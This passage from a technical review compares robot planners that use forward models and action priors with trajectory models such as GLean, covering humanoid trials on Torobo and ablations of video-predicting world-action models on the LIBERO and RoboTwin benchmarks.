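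*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of Matsumoto and Tani's suggestion. Its planner, ALPS, uses only recorded data to steer simulated bodies through mazes: a ball with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight joints, like the arm in the block task, and a humanoid with 21. ALPS groups the recorded states into clusters, finds the shortest chain of clusters to the goal, and uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) with a learned forward model to reach the next cluster. Its action prior is a network that learned to copy the actions the recorded body took on its way to a state some steps later.

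Shehmar and colleagues then tested versions of the planner with parts removed, retuning the settings for each. The table gives average success over eight training runs for the versions that kept the chain of clusters.

| Maze and training data | Search without prior | Prior without search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large maze, goal-reaching data | 100% | 44% | 80% |
| Ant, large maze, goal-reaching data | 0% | 90% | 93% |
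| Ant, large maze, noisy exploration | 11% | 43% | 90% |
| Humanoid, medium maze, goal-reaching data | 0% | 86% | 89% |
| Humanoid, large maze, goal-reaching data | 0% | 58% | 56% |

Searching with the forward model but no prior scored 0 per cent in all eight ant and humanoid mazes with goal-reaching data, as it did in the block task. Adding the prior raised success to between 56 and 97 per cent. (For one humanoid maze, the full planner scored 56 per cent in this test but 39 per cent in the paper's main results.) The forward model was the same in both cases, so it can't have caused the zeros. This strongly supports the view that Matsumoto and Tani's baseline failed because it lacked a prior.

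Shehmar and colleagues suspect two causes. CEM converges slowly when it starts from random noise, and random actions take the forward model outside its training data. Results with the noisy recordings, which cover a wider range of actions, support the second explanation. With these recordings, the search without a prior reached 47 per cent in the medium ant maze and 11 per cent in the large one.

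The results in the middle column are more favourable to GLean's approach. In most of these mazes, copying habitual actions towards the next cluster worked almost as well without a search through a forward model as with one. For the ant and the humanoid, the search made a large difference only in the large ant maze with noisy data, where it raised success from 43 to 90 per cent. For the ball, success came mostly from the search, and the prior made the results worse. The ball has only two controls, so the search can cover the possibilities without the prior, which seems to have learned to stand still near goals.

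ALPS succeeded in 68 per cent of trials with one block but only 2 per cent with two, where the best rival reached 40 per cent without planning through a model. Shehmar and colleagues attribute this to their distance measure, which puts two situations far apart if an irrelevant block is in a different place. Their maze results may therefore be a poor guide to how ALPS would do on Matsumoto and Tani's task, which also has two blocks.

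Search without a prior can succeed on simpler tasks. In *PRISM*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a forward model trained on camera images for four such tasks in simulation, including Push-T and moving a cube with an arm. With 128 candidate plans per round and no prior, the sampling planner MPPI succeeded in 44 to 73 per cent of trials, depending on the task. They then trained a small network on the forward model's image features to predict useful actions and its uncertainty about them, and used this network as a prior to guide the sampling. This raised success by 12 to 35 percentage points across the four tasks and three sample sizes. With the prior, 32 candidates did better than 128 without it on every task. Combining the prior with search also did better on all four tasks than executing the prior's best guess without search.

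The size of the search also affected success. With CEM on Push-T and no prior, success rose from 13 per cent with 32 candidates to 81 per cent with 64 and 91 per cent with 128. At 128 candidates, the prior added only 2 percentage points. A forward-model planner that almost always fails may therefore only need a bigger search, at least when the action has two dimensions. The gradient search in the GLean study, by contrast, had to choose eight joint angles at each of 80 steps.

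Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of bad training data by replacing a share of the recorded actions with random ones and retraining the prior. With a quarter of the recordings corrupted, success on the cube task fell from 83 to 53 per cent, close to the 48 per cent of the planner without a prior. With all of them corrupted, the prior was useless but did no clear harm, because its uncertainty rose and the planner gave it less weight. A prior also can't make up for a poor forward model. When they built the forward model on a different image encoder, success on Push-T was 3 to 5 per cent without the prior and 10 to 15 per cent with it.

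How much the prior contributes also depends on the information it receives. In *FF-JEPA* (2026), the prior proposes plausible actions without any information about the task or goal. Alone, it solved about 4 per cent of the simulated manipulation tasks in LIBERO-Goal, while CEM without it solved 68 per cent. Starting CEM from the prior added 21 percentage points. In the maze experiments, the prior did receive the next target, which helps to explain why it did so well there without search. Sometimes a prior mainly reduces computation. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), the planner needed 1,432 model evaluations per decision with a learned prior and 3,902 without it to reach the same success rate.

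Keeping the prior and the forward model separate also helps when the robot changes. Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, trained one diffusion model to propose sequences of actions and another to predict their consequences. When they simulated a faulty motor, they retrained only the forward model, on a small amount of new data, because a fault changes what an action does but not which actions are worth considering. Diffuser, which learns states and actions as one joint distribution, struggled to adapt. GLean would probably struggle too, because its network also learns body positions and their effects together.

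These results largely answer the 2020 comparison by showing that a forward model can plan from a limited record of experience if a prior keeps its search near familiar actions. Without a prior, it often fails on bodies with many joints. But the prior often accounts for most of the success, so the results also support Matsumoto and Tani's larger point about habit. Neither ALPS nor PRISM was tested against GLean, and a fair comparison on the block task would give both kinds of planner a prior.

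### Useful models without a prediction objective

All the planners above train their models to predict. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, found that a useful model can develop without being trained to predict. At each step, their agent sees the real world with some probability p, and otherwise sees the output of an internal network that takes the previous observation and the agent's action as input. Training rewards the agent for doing its task well and never compares the internal network's output with reality.

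One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. Agents could still do this when they saw one real frame in ten, and managed it about half the time when they saw one in twenty. To find out what the agents' internal networks had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new controllers entirely inside those networks, then tested them in the real simulation. The best controllers swung the pole up but balanced it only briefly. Some of the networks worked better for this than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict, but making the predictive network ten times wider removed the advantage.

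The models that emerged were partial. In a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, a typical network reliably predicted what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left. The agent could still get around well using the directions it had learned. In a car-racing game, agents coped with 70 per cent of the frames missing. Their networks predicted upcoming bends, and sometimes bends that were not there.

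Freeman and colleagues use a simple case to explain why a wrong model can still be good enough. Near the upright position, a light pole of length L on a cart of mass M obeys

θ̈ = (g/L) θ + u/(ML),

where θ is the pole's angle, g is gravity and u is the control force. If the controller sets u = u₁θ + u₂θ̇, the pole stays up whenever u₂ is negative and u₁ is below −Mg. Take a cart of 1 kg and gravity of 10 m/s². An engineer whose model puts gravity at 15 will choose a u₁ below −15, which also works in reality. An engineer whose model puts it at 5 might choose −7, and the pole will fall. The first model is as inaccurate as the second, but its error is on the safe side.

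This experiment doesn't show that an agent can do without a forward model, because the internal network takes an action and returns the next observation, as a forward model does. It just wasn't trained with a forward model's objective. A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a reason to expect predictive knowledge in capable agents, but it assumes competence at a wide range of goals, and each of these agents had one task. The patchy grid-world networks fit better with the finding by Lu, Wu and colleagues that an agent's choices may reveal some transitions accurately and others not at all.

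Later planners such as ALPS and PRISM again used forward models trained on prediction error. PRISM also provides a converse to the 2019 result, since training its model to predict the effects of actions gave the model much of the information needed to propose them. A small network could infer the action between two consecutive images from the trained model's features, explaining 61 to 99 per cent of the variation in the actions across the four tasks. With features from an untrained copy of the model, it explained almost none in three tasks and 9 per cent in the fourth.

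## Trials on physical robots

A physical robot's camera locates objects imprecisely and after a delay, and a hand that arrives slightly off target pushes the object away. Tani's laboratory at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology has tested GLean's successors on a humanoid since 2022. Other groups have run forward-model planners on robot arms and used a forward model to train a walking robot.

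### T-GLean on a humanoid

Matsumoto and colleagues ran T-GLean on Torobo, a humanoid made by Tokyo Robotics. The network controlled 14 joints, six in each arm and two at the hips. A red cylinder stood in front of the robot in a workspace of 36 by 31 cm, with a platform 42 cm wide at the far edge. Each goal was either to grasp the cylinder with both arms and set it down at a given point on the platform, or to grasp it and swing it up and down.

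The training data consisted of 200 clean, scripted movements, 120 of placing and 80 of swinging, each up to 204 time steps long. The researchers moved the robot by hand into several poses, calculated the remaining poses, and interpolated between them. They then played the resulting movements back on the robot and recorded its real joint angles.

In the placing test, the robot reached for ten randomly chosen goals and typically missed by 0.10 of the range of the data, which is about 4 cm if that range is the width of the platform. The simulated agent typically missed by about 0.03 of its range. Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the robot's larger error to the camera tracking, which was least precise at the far edge of the workspace, where the platform stood. They don't report how many grasps failed. In the swinging test, with the cylinder in three different positions, the deviation was only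 0.015. But this figure compares each swing with the closest recorded one, so it measures how well the robot reproduces recorded swings rather than how well it reaches new goals.

The researchers also tested whether the robot could recognise a person's goal. An experimenter moved the cylinder as the robot would have moved it, while the robot followed it with its head. The network correctly identified placing in three of five trials (95 per cent interval 23 to 88 per cent) and swinging in all five (57 to 100 per cent). With so few trials, the difference could be chance. When the experimenter copied the robot's movement poorly, the free energy rose and the network's identifications became unreliable.

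### Moving the object just before the grasp

T-GLean replans about ten times a second, so it should be able to respond when something changes. *Incremental Learning of Goal-Directed Actions in a Dynamic Environment by a Robot* (2023) tested this on the same humanoid. The robot had to pick up an object about 11 cm across and place it at a goal in the far part of a 36 cm workspace. The training data consisted of 120 movements, again scripted and then played back on the robot.

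The researchers first compared three values of the meta-prior. They trained ten networks for each value, ranked them by training loss, and discarded the top three and the bottom three, because a badly trained network can make the robot move dangerously. They tested the remaining four on five new arrangements of object and goal. The lowest value produced unstable plans. The highest sometimes made the robot ignore its sensors and either push the object to the place where it usually grasped or carry it to the wrong goal. The middle value did slightly better than the highest, so they used it for the rest of the study.

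The researchers then introduced two disturbances. In one, a sound at step 15 cued the experimenter to move the object just before the robot's hands closed on it. In the other, the goal changed at step 140, after the robot had put the object down. Moving the object raised the final distance between object and goal to about three times its undisturbed level, and changing the goal had a roughly similar effect. Most of the undisturbed error came from a fixed mismatch between the goal scale and the camera's view. On a better calibrated robot, the undisturbed error would have been smaller, and the ratio of disturbed to undisturbed error would have been larger.

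The robot could easily have reached the object's new position from its starting posture, but delays in changing its plan caused failures. The experimenter took about a second to react and move the object, and the robot's head then had to turn to find it. By the time the plan changed, the hands were sometimes already touching the object. The robot then pushed it further away, or gripped it with the edges of its hands and dropped or misplaced it.

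The researchers also varied the meta-prior while the robot was planning. They set it to one fifth or five times its training value, separately for the past and future parts of the planning window. Over 20 trials per setting, none of these changes made a clear difference. Loosening the prior probably could not produce regripping, since none of the 120 recorded movements included it. In a few trials, the robot dragged the object to the new goal, which it had never practised, but not reliably.

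### Repair by guided examples and rehearsal

The experimenter then taught the robot to cope with the disturbances. While the robot carried out its own plan, the experimenter physically guided its hands whenever it gripped the object badly, released it too early or failed to respond to a new goal. The robot recorded what it sensed during these movements, and three such examples for each disturbance served as new training data.

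Training a network on three new examples alone would tend to overwrite what it had already learned, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is to mix in the old data, but here the network generated practice movements from its learned prior, so the researchers did not have to store the original recordings. They call this mental rehearsal. For the first disturbance, they mixed the three guided examples with 57 generated movements, so the guided examples made up 5 per cent of the training set. For the second, which required a longer movement, they used 17 generated movements, raising the share to 15 per cent.

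| Test | Final error before guided examples | Final error after both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Baseline | Slightly below baseline |
| Object moved before the grasp | About 3 times baseline | Near baseline |
| Goal moved after placing | Similar to the row above | Near baseline |

The robot could still do the first task after learning the second. It also needed less help, since the experimenter applied less force to its arms when the goal changed.

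The guided examples used different object and goal positions from the tests, so the robot did not simply memorise the examples. However, both used the same two disturbances at the same two time steps. The robot learned to handle these disturbances, which is different from learning to recover in general, for example when an object slips from its hands halfway to the goal. One of the researchers also did all the disturbing, guiding and judging. The repair resembles retraining a forward model on the cases where its planner goes wrong.

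### Learning from ten episodes

In the 2023 study, the robot moved by itself while a person corrected it. Fukushima and Tani (2026), in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, tested whether this way of teaching is better than the usual one, in which the robot goes limp and a person moves it through the whole task. Torobo had to pick up a cylinder from anywhere in a workspace 36 cm across and return it to the centre. It received up to ten guided episodes of 65 seconds each, training on each before receiving the next, for a total of about 11 minutes of guided movement.

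After each episode, the network generated 1,023 practice movements from its prior. Each round of training used the new episode and seven of these movements, chosen at random. The researchers repeated the procedure with three sets of object positions, and each time the robot attempted the task without help on ten new positions. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and its reaching and placing errors were both below a limit.

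One of the experimenters was the human tutor and so could have influenced the result. To control for this, Fukushima and Tani repeated the experiment with an AI tutor, a second PV-RNN trained on 555 computer-generated movements. In the two-way condition, the robot's next hand position was a blend of two predictions:

next position = (1 − w) × robot's prediction + w × tutor's prediction,

where w = 1 − exp(−10δ), and δ is the gap between the two predictions divided by the variation the tutor expects at that moment. The tutor ignores any gap with δ of 1 or less. For larger gaps, w is at least 0.99995, so for each coordinate the tutor in effect either leaves the robot alone or takes over completely.

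| Tutor | Error limit | Success, robot passive | Success, robot acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 mm | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Human | 44 mm | 10.0% | 76.7% |
| AI | 65 mm | 26.7% | 83.3% |
| AI | 44 mm | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials involving only three trained networks, but the gap is large under both tutors. Fukushima and Tani think it arises because a person moving a limp robot takes a slightly different path with different timing every time. When the robot acts, its own habits steady the movement, and the tutor changes only what the new object position requires. The recorded paths support this explanation, since they were more alike in the two-way condition and the network fitted them with a lower training loss. With a passive robot, success declined in the later episodes as inconsistent examples accumulated. In one test, the network trained this way stopped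 less than halfway through and held the same posture from then on. Fukushima and Tani suggest that it was averaging incompatible examples, as an inverse model may do.

This study is strong evidence that a trajectory model can learn a useful habit from very little experience, but weaker evidence about planning, because the robot received no goal. The cylinder always had to return to the same spot, and the network fitted its latent variables to recent sensations and took the next movement from its prior. The tests did not include moving the cylinder during the grasp, so they do not show whether this kind of teaching would have prevented the 2023 failures.

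### Trials that stopped short of the robot

Two other PV-RNN studies used recordings from physical robots but did not let the network control one. One, *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025), used Dry-AIREC, a humanoid with two seven-jointed arms. An operator using a motion-capture system steered the robot through two tasks, lifting an 8 kg mannequin on a bed from lying to sitting and wiping its body with a towel. The researchers trained the network on 18 recordings, nine per task, and tested it on six more.

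The network predicted 32,256 image values and 28 joint angles and torques at each step, compared with two values for the object's position in the T-GLean trials. It could still predict detailed images when it received only coarse 16 × 16 ones, and it did this better when it also received the joint readings. Training on more lifting movements made its predictions for wiping slightly worse, but training on more wiping movements did not make its predictions for lifting worse. All of these results are prediction errors on recorded data, so they include no success rate or test of how the robot would respond to a disturbance. Even with the coarse images, inference ran at about three steps per second, while Torobo's controller needs ten.

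A low prediction error can also hide a failure. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024) describes a related network trained on recordings of a robot arm moving coloured blocks. The network received goals as sentences, such as "put green on blue", and its planned movements were compared with recorded ones. When it failed on a new combination of words, the plan usually moved the wrong block or did the wrong thing with the right block. These plans still resembled the correct movement, which probably kept the average error low even where the task would have failed. The caregiving results need the same caution until the network behind them controls a robot.

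### Forward-model planners on robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a forward model for robot arms in two stages. They first trained a large network on more than a million hours of internet video, without action data, to predict hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict how the first network's image features change when an arm moves. The second stage used under 62 hours of recordings, containing about 23,000 movements, both successful and failed. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the features of the next image from the current image, the gripper's position and a proposed action.

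The robot plans toward a photograph of the desired result. It uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted results have features closest to the photograph's, and it replans after every action. Assran and colleagues limited each action to about 13 cm because larger movements are unusual in the training data, so the limit works as a crude action prior.

The planner controlled Franka arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, using one uncalibrated camera. In tests of reaching alone, the gripper came within 4 cm of its target each time. Each laboratory ran ten trials of each task. Averaged over the two, the planner succeeded in 100 per cent of trials at reaching, 65 per cent at grasping a cup and 25 per cent at grasping a box. When it had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with the cup and 65 per cent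 with the box.

Picking up and placing an object succeeded more often than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp. One possible reason is that the planner received only one goal image for the grasp but three for the longer task: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. The planner pursued each for a fixed number of steps. Because a person had already split up the task, the planner didn't have to work out that it needed to grasp the object before moving it to the destination.

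Some newer planners need much less data from the real robot. *World Action Planner* (2026) combines a vision-language model, a forward model that predicts video, and the robot's standard controller. It adapted the forward model to a real scene with only ten exploratory movements, all of which failed. The planner then succeeded 70 per cent of the time on one of two tasks and 60 per cent on the other. In one case, the forward model correctly predicted a successful placement, although none of the ten movements had achieved one.

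This result shows an advantage of taking actions as input. A failed movement is still a correct example of what an action does, so a forward model can learn from it. A trajectory model trained on the same ten failures would learn only that the robot usually fails. Before it could learn to succeed, someone would have to label each movement with the result it achieved, or add successful examples, as the Torobo researchers did by guiding the robot's hands.

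Another route is to train in simulation and transfer the result to a real robot. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) did this with a system that fits a wrench to a nut by combining planning through a learned model with policy learning. On the real robot, the system aligned the wrench in 74 per cent of 31 trials with the nut size used in training. With two sizes not used in training, it succeeded in 80 and 33 per cent of 15 trials each. A similar planner scored lower on every size, but the intervals overlap widely. For the size used in training, they are 57 to 86 per cent for the new system and 44 to 76 per cent for the other planner.

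These planners also limit their search in ways that simulation experiments support. For example, *DexLatentWorld* (2026), which has run on an arm with a many-fingered hand, plans five steps ahead and draws its first candidate movements from a bell curve fitted to training data. It also compares the best candidate with not moving, so it can stay still when every movement it has tried looks worse.

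### A walking robot trained inside a forward model

Li and colleagues trained a walking policy inside their forward model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 joints that follows commanded speeds. The forward model learned from 6 million time steps in a simulator, equal to about 33 hours of walking at the robot's 50 steps per second. While walking, the robot runs only the policy, which takes about a millisecond per step, and doesn't search over actions.

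On the physical robot, the policy earned a tracking reward of 0.90, the same as a policy trained in the ordinary way on 250 million simulator steps. Learning the forward model took 50 minutes and training the policy inside it took another five, compared with ten minutes for the ordinary method. The forward model therefore reduced the simulated experience needed but not the training time. Li and colleagues see it as useful where no fast and accurate simulator exists, and acknowledge that well-tuned training in a good simulator still gives better results.

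Early in training, the policy exploited the model's errors, as planners can, by finding movements that earned more reward in the model than in the simulator. The gap narrowed during training. Starting without a pre-trained model remained difficult because the policy's exploration took it to situations the model predicted wrongly. For this reason, and to avoid damaging the robot, Li and colleagues collected the training data in simulation. The forward model's success on hardware therefore depends on a simulator, which many robot tasks lack.

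### Comparing the two groups of trials

None of these trials tested a trajectory model and a forward-model planner on the same robot with the same data. The T-GLean trials on Torobo had no forward-model baseline. Assran and colleagues compared their planner with a policy that imitates recorded actions and a video generator that takes actions as input, neither of which is a trajectory model like GLean. The trials also differ in their training data and tasks.

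| Trial | Experience used in training | View of the outside world | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 200 movements on the same robot | Two head angles that follow the object | Kind of action and a position |
| Fukushima and Tani | 10 guided episodes on the same robot | Two coordinates of the object | None, always the same task |
| Assran and colleagues | Under 62 hours from other arms, plus internet video | One colour camera | One to three photographs |
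| Li and colleagues | 6 million simulated steps | None, only body sensing | A commanded speed |

The difference in training data doesn't show which method learns more efficiently, because the tasks differed. V-JEPA 2-AC trained on about 340 times as much robot time as Fukushima and Tani's network, but it worked in new rooms with new objects, while Torobo always handled a similar cylinder on the same table. A trajectory model might need far more data to do what V-JEPA 2-AC does, and a forward model might need far less to move one cylinder.

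Differences in sensing also make the success rates hard to compare. Torobo's tracking program gave the network the object's position, so the network did not have to find the object in an image. V-JEPA 2-AC had to judge depth from a single camera, and some of its failed grasps may be due to vision rather than planning. The success criteria also differ, since placing a 12 cm cylinder within 65 mm of its target allows more error than closing a gripper on a box.

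Torobo received only the final position and relied on its learned habit for the reaching, grasping and lifting, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC also received photographs of the intermediate stages when the task was long. The Torobo trials are therefore better evidence that a planner can fill in a long movement by itself, though only one much like those it has practised. The V-JEPA 2-AC trials on Franka arms are better evidence that a planner can work in unfamiliar surroundings.

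The clearest results on disturbance come from Torobo, which coped badly, and ANYmal, which kept its balance after unexpected impacts and on changing terrain. This contrast isn't evidence for forward models in themselves, because ANYmal's walking policy trained on far more varied experience and didn't plan while it walked. A fairer test would be to give Torobo a forward-model planner with an action prior, train it on the same 120 movements, and have someone move the object before the grasp. That planner might choose a better correction than T-GLean did, but it too would have to predict the effect of a hand pushing an object off centre without any recording of one.

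## Ablations of large robot models that predict video and actions

The robots in the physical trials differed in body, data and task, so those trials could not show which part of a system mattered. An *ablation* changes one part and keeps the rest the same. In 2026 several groups ran ablations on large robot models built from video generators to test whether a robot has to predict the future to act.

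### World-action models

A *world-action model* is a large robot model trained to predict future video and actions together. Many start as generators trained on ordinary web video and are then trained further on robot recordings. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. A joint model generates future frames and actions in one process. A plan-then-act model generates the frames first and then uses an inverse model to produce the actions, the same order as in GLean.

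Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the plan-then-act design as

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv,

where o is the current camera view, l the instruction, v the future video and a the next run of actions. Suppose the model gives a 70 per cent chance to videos in which the arm passes a cup on the left. Its inverse part turns the shoulder left in 90 per cent of those cases and in 20 per cent of the others. Overall, the robot turns left 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 per cent of the time.

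A direct policy also computes the left-hand side of the equation. The usual direct policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which maps images and an instruction straight to actions. A VLA could in principle turn left 69 per cent of the time without predicting any video. The equation therefore doesn't show whether predicting video is worthwhile, which depends on how well each kind of model learns from limited robot data.

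| System | What it computes at run time | Does it take a proposed action as input? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct policy | p(a \| o, l) | No |
| Plan-then-act model | p(v \| o, l), then p(a \| o, l, v) | No |
| Joint model | p(v, a \| o, l) | No |
| Planner with a forward model | p(v \| o, a) for many candidate actions | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. For them, a world model predicts what follows from a given action, while a world-action model is a policy that need not contain a separate world model when it runs.

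### Fast-WAM: skipping the future at run time

Generating video is slow because every short run of actions takes several passes through a network with billions of parameters. Yuan and colleagues asked whether the robot needs to generate video when it acts, or whether the model benefits only from having learned to predict it.

Fast-WAM joins Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, to a network of 1 billion parameters that generates the next 32 actions. Both parts train by *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion. Training mixes a recorded example y with random noise ε,

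y_t = (1 − t) y + t ε,

and the network learns to predict the direction ε − y. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows its own predictions back to t = 0, here in ten steps. The training loss is the action error plus a weighted video error.

A mask blocks the action network's access to the future frames, so it receives only the video network's internal features for the current view. Yuan and colleagues can therefore delete the future frames at run time without changing the action network's input. They compared this model with two versions that generate future frames and one that was not trained on video prediction.

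| Version | Video prediction in training | Future at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Generated with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

RoboTwin and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks, with about 50 two-armed tasks and 40 one-armed tasks respectively. Skipping prediction of the future at run time changed scores by about one point either way. Dropping video prediction from training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO.

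These averages combine very different results on individual tasks. In clean scenes, the joint version opened a microwave in 3 per cent of trials, against 62 per cent for Fast-WAM. The video-first version put a can in a basket in 37 per cent of trials, against 71 per cent for Fast-WAM, but placed a stapler on a pad in 89 per cent, against 77 per cent. Neither version was consistently better or worse than Fast-WAM across tasks.

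Yuan and colleagues also trained the models on 60 hours of towel folding by a physical robot under human control. The version trained without video prediction succeeded 10 per cent of the time and took the longest. The other three performed similarly to one another. The video-first version succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished sooner and computed its actions in 190 ms, compared with 810 ms for the video-first version. A VLA called π0.5, which had already been trained on a lot of other robot data, folded towels faster and more reliably than all four.

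Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be valuable mainly as a training signal, but their tests had little chance of detecting a benefit from predicting video while the robot acts. RoboTwin scores each model in clean scenes and in randomized ones, with changed backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, but 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations also came from randomized scenes. The RoboTwin leaderboard allows training only on clean demonstrations. Under that rule, Fast-WAM succeeded in 77.8 per cent of clean trials and 1.9 per cent of randomized ones, according to results collected in *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026).

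### The same comparison outside familiar conditions

In September 2026, Zhou, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, using Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings. Their two models differ only in the mask, which controls whether the action network can read the future frames while the video network is generating them. In the model where it can't, the frames are absent at run time.

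They then made the LIBERO benchmark harder in three ways. In one test, they changed the lighting, camera position, object layout and other conditions without retraining the model. In another, they cut the demonstrations for each task from 40–50 to 10. In the third, they withheld one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks from training. In one version of this test, the model saw nothing of the withheld tasks, and in the other, its video part trained on recordings of them without actions.

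| Test on LIBERO | Future at run time | No future at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed conditions | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Withheld tasks, never seen | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Withheld tasks, seen only in video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The near tie on familiar tasks reproduces Fast-WAM's result, and the other rows show differences that result did not reveal. The last row also fits the equation for plan-then-act models. A recording without actions can teach the model what the new task looks like, which is p(v | o, l). The model has already learned from other tasks which movements go with which changes in the picture, which is p(a | o, l, v). A model whose actions never depend on the future cannot combine the two, so the extra video raised its success by less than 4 points.

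Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on a physical two-armed robot. The scores below are the average share of subgoals completed over 30 trials per task. The table includes their own model, Simple-WAM, which makes a single pass over the future frames without generating them.

| Test on the physical robot | Future generated | Simple-WAM | No future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.0% | 85.3% | 87.6% |
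| Changed conditions | 68.3% | 69.2% | 25.2% |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 66.7% | 69.6% | 37.2% |
| New task, seen only in video | 68.9% | 87.8% | 10.0% |

Two other groups report results in the same direction. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, trained models with and without future video on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings, and tested them on tasks and scenes outside it. The version without future video succeeded in 9.2 per cent of simulated trials and 13.3 per cent of real ones, compared with 96.7 and 80.0 per cent for the version that generated the video first. When the robot had to put three blocks in a bowl, the version without future video placed at least one block in 80 per cent of trials but never all three. It sometimes handled objects the instruction had not mentioned, or gave up on the right object after a missed grasp.

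*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) compared two matched pairs of models. Basing actions on the predicted future raised success by about 16 and 15 points under changed conditions, but lowered it by about 2 and 4 points on familiar tasks in another benchmark. Predicting the future at run time therefore seems to help mainly in situations the robot's recordings did not cover, and can slightly reduce success otherwise.

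### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues next tested how much of the future the model has to generate. They stopped the video network of the trained model that generates the future after the first of its ten passes. In that pass, the network's input for the future frames is pure noise, and the action network uses the resulting features.

On one of LIBERO's four task groups, this single pass beat the model without the future by 26 points under changed conditions and by 90 points on withheld tasks seen in video. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points in any test, and under changed conditions they lowered success by at least 1.6 points.

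The training objective explains why noise can help. At t = 1 the input is pure noise ε, which carries no information about the recorded future y. The network must predict ε − y, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is ε − E[y | o, l]. Subtracting this from the input leaves E[y | o, l], the average future given the current view o and the instruction l. A well-trained network therefore has to estimate the future in its first pass. Later passes turn the average into one particular sharp video.

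An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this reading. They trained versions in which the action network received zeros or learned filler values instead of the noisy frames. On withheld tasks seen in video, success fell from 97.2 per cent with noise to 9.8 per cent with zeros and 10.6 per cent with the filler. The input had to be the kind from which the generator had learned to predict video, and extra room for computation was not enough.

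Simple-WAM builds on this finding. It trains on pure noise half the time and makes only the first pass when it runs. Under changed conditions on LIBERO, it succeeded in 79.5 per cent of trials, compared with 67.7 per cent for the model that generates the future. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar camera view corrupts generated frames but can't corrupt pure noise. Simple-WAM takes 75 ms to produce each sequence of actions, compared with 287 ms for full generation and 62 ms with no future.

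These results show that the robot can act without producing a picture of what will happen, but outside familiar conditions it seems to need to work out what is likely to happen next and let that shape its action. Skipping the picture removes a way to catch mistakes, since an engineer can watch a predicted video and notice that it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a policy uses only internal features, it is hard to tell whether it is using information about the future or something that merely correlates with the task.

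An average future can also be useless. If the arm could pass a cup on either side, the average of the two videos shows it going through the cup. LIBERO's instructions and scenes probably leave little ambiguity of this kind, but DROID's recordings are more varied. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the features must identify which future the robot is heading for, and they report that a model trained on noise unrelated to the recorded future fits DROID poorly.

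iWAM trains its action network on video features and recorded actions that belong to the same future. It can do this because flow matching can run backwards, so each noise vector corresponds to one future. During training, iWAM runs a recorded future back to its noise vector and gives the action network the features from a single pass at that vector. For one pass to contain enough information, iWAM also has to learn the average direction of the whole path from noise to video, not just the direction of the first step. At run time, the robot draws a noise vector at random, which selects a future. On DROID, iWAM came close to the success rate of the video-first model with about a sixth of the delay.

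Simple-WAM trains on unrelated noise and still works on simulated tasks and four real-world ones. On both accounts, the robot doesn't need finished video. They differ on whether an average forecast is enough, and the answer may depend on how many different futures the training data contain.

### How the robots behave

A robot's success rate gives little information about how it succeeds. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven published robot models on LIBERO and measured, among other things, how far each robot moved objects it should have left alone.

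| Model | Predicts the future | Success | Movement of wrong objects | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | At run time, with the actions | 98.0% | 0.011 | 956 ms |
| LingBot-VA | At run time, before the actions | 98.0% | 0.157 | 4,701 ms |
| VLA-JEPA | In training only | 97.1% | 0.030 | 1,588 ms |
| Fast-WAM | In training only | 95.3% | 0.212 | 1,418 ms |
| π0.5 | No | 96.6% | 0.211 | 100 ms |
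| X-VLA | No | 95.8% | 0.220 | 329 ms |
| π0 | No | 66.9% | 0.225 | 194 ms |

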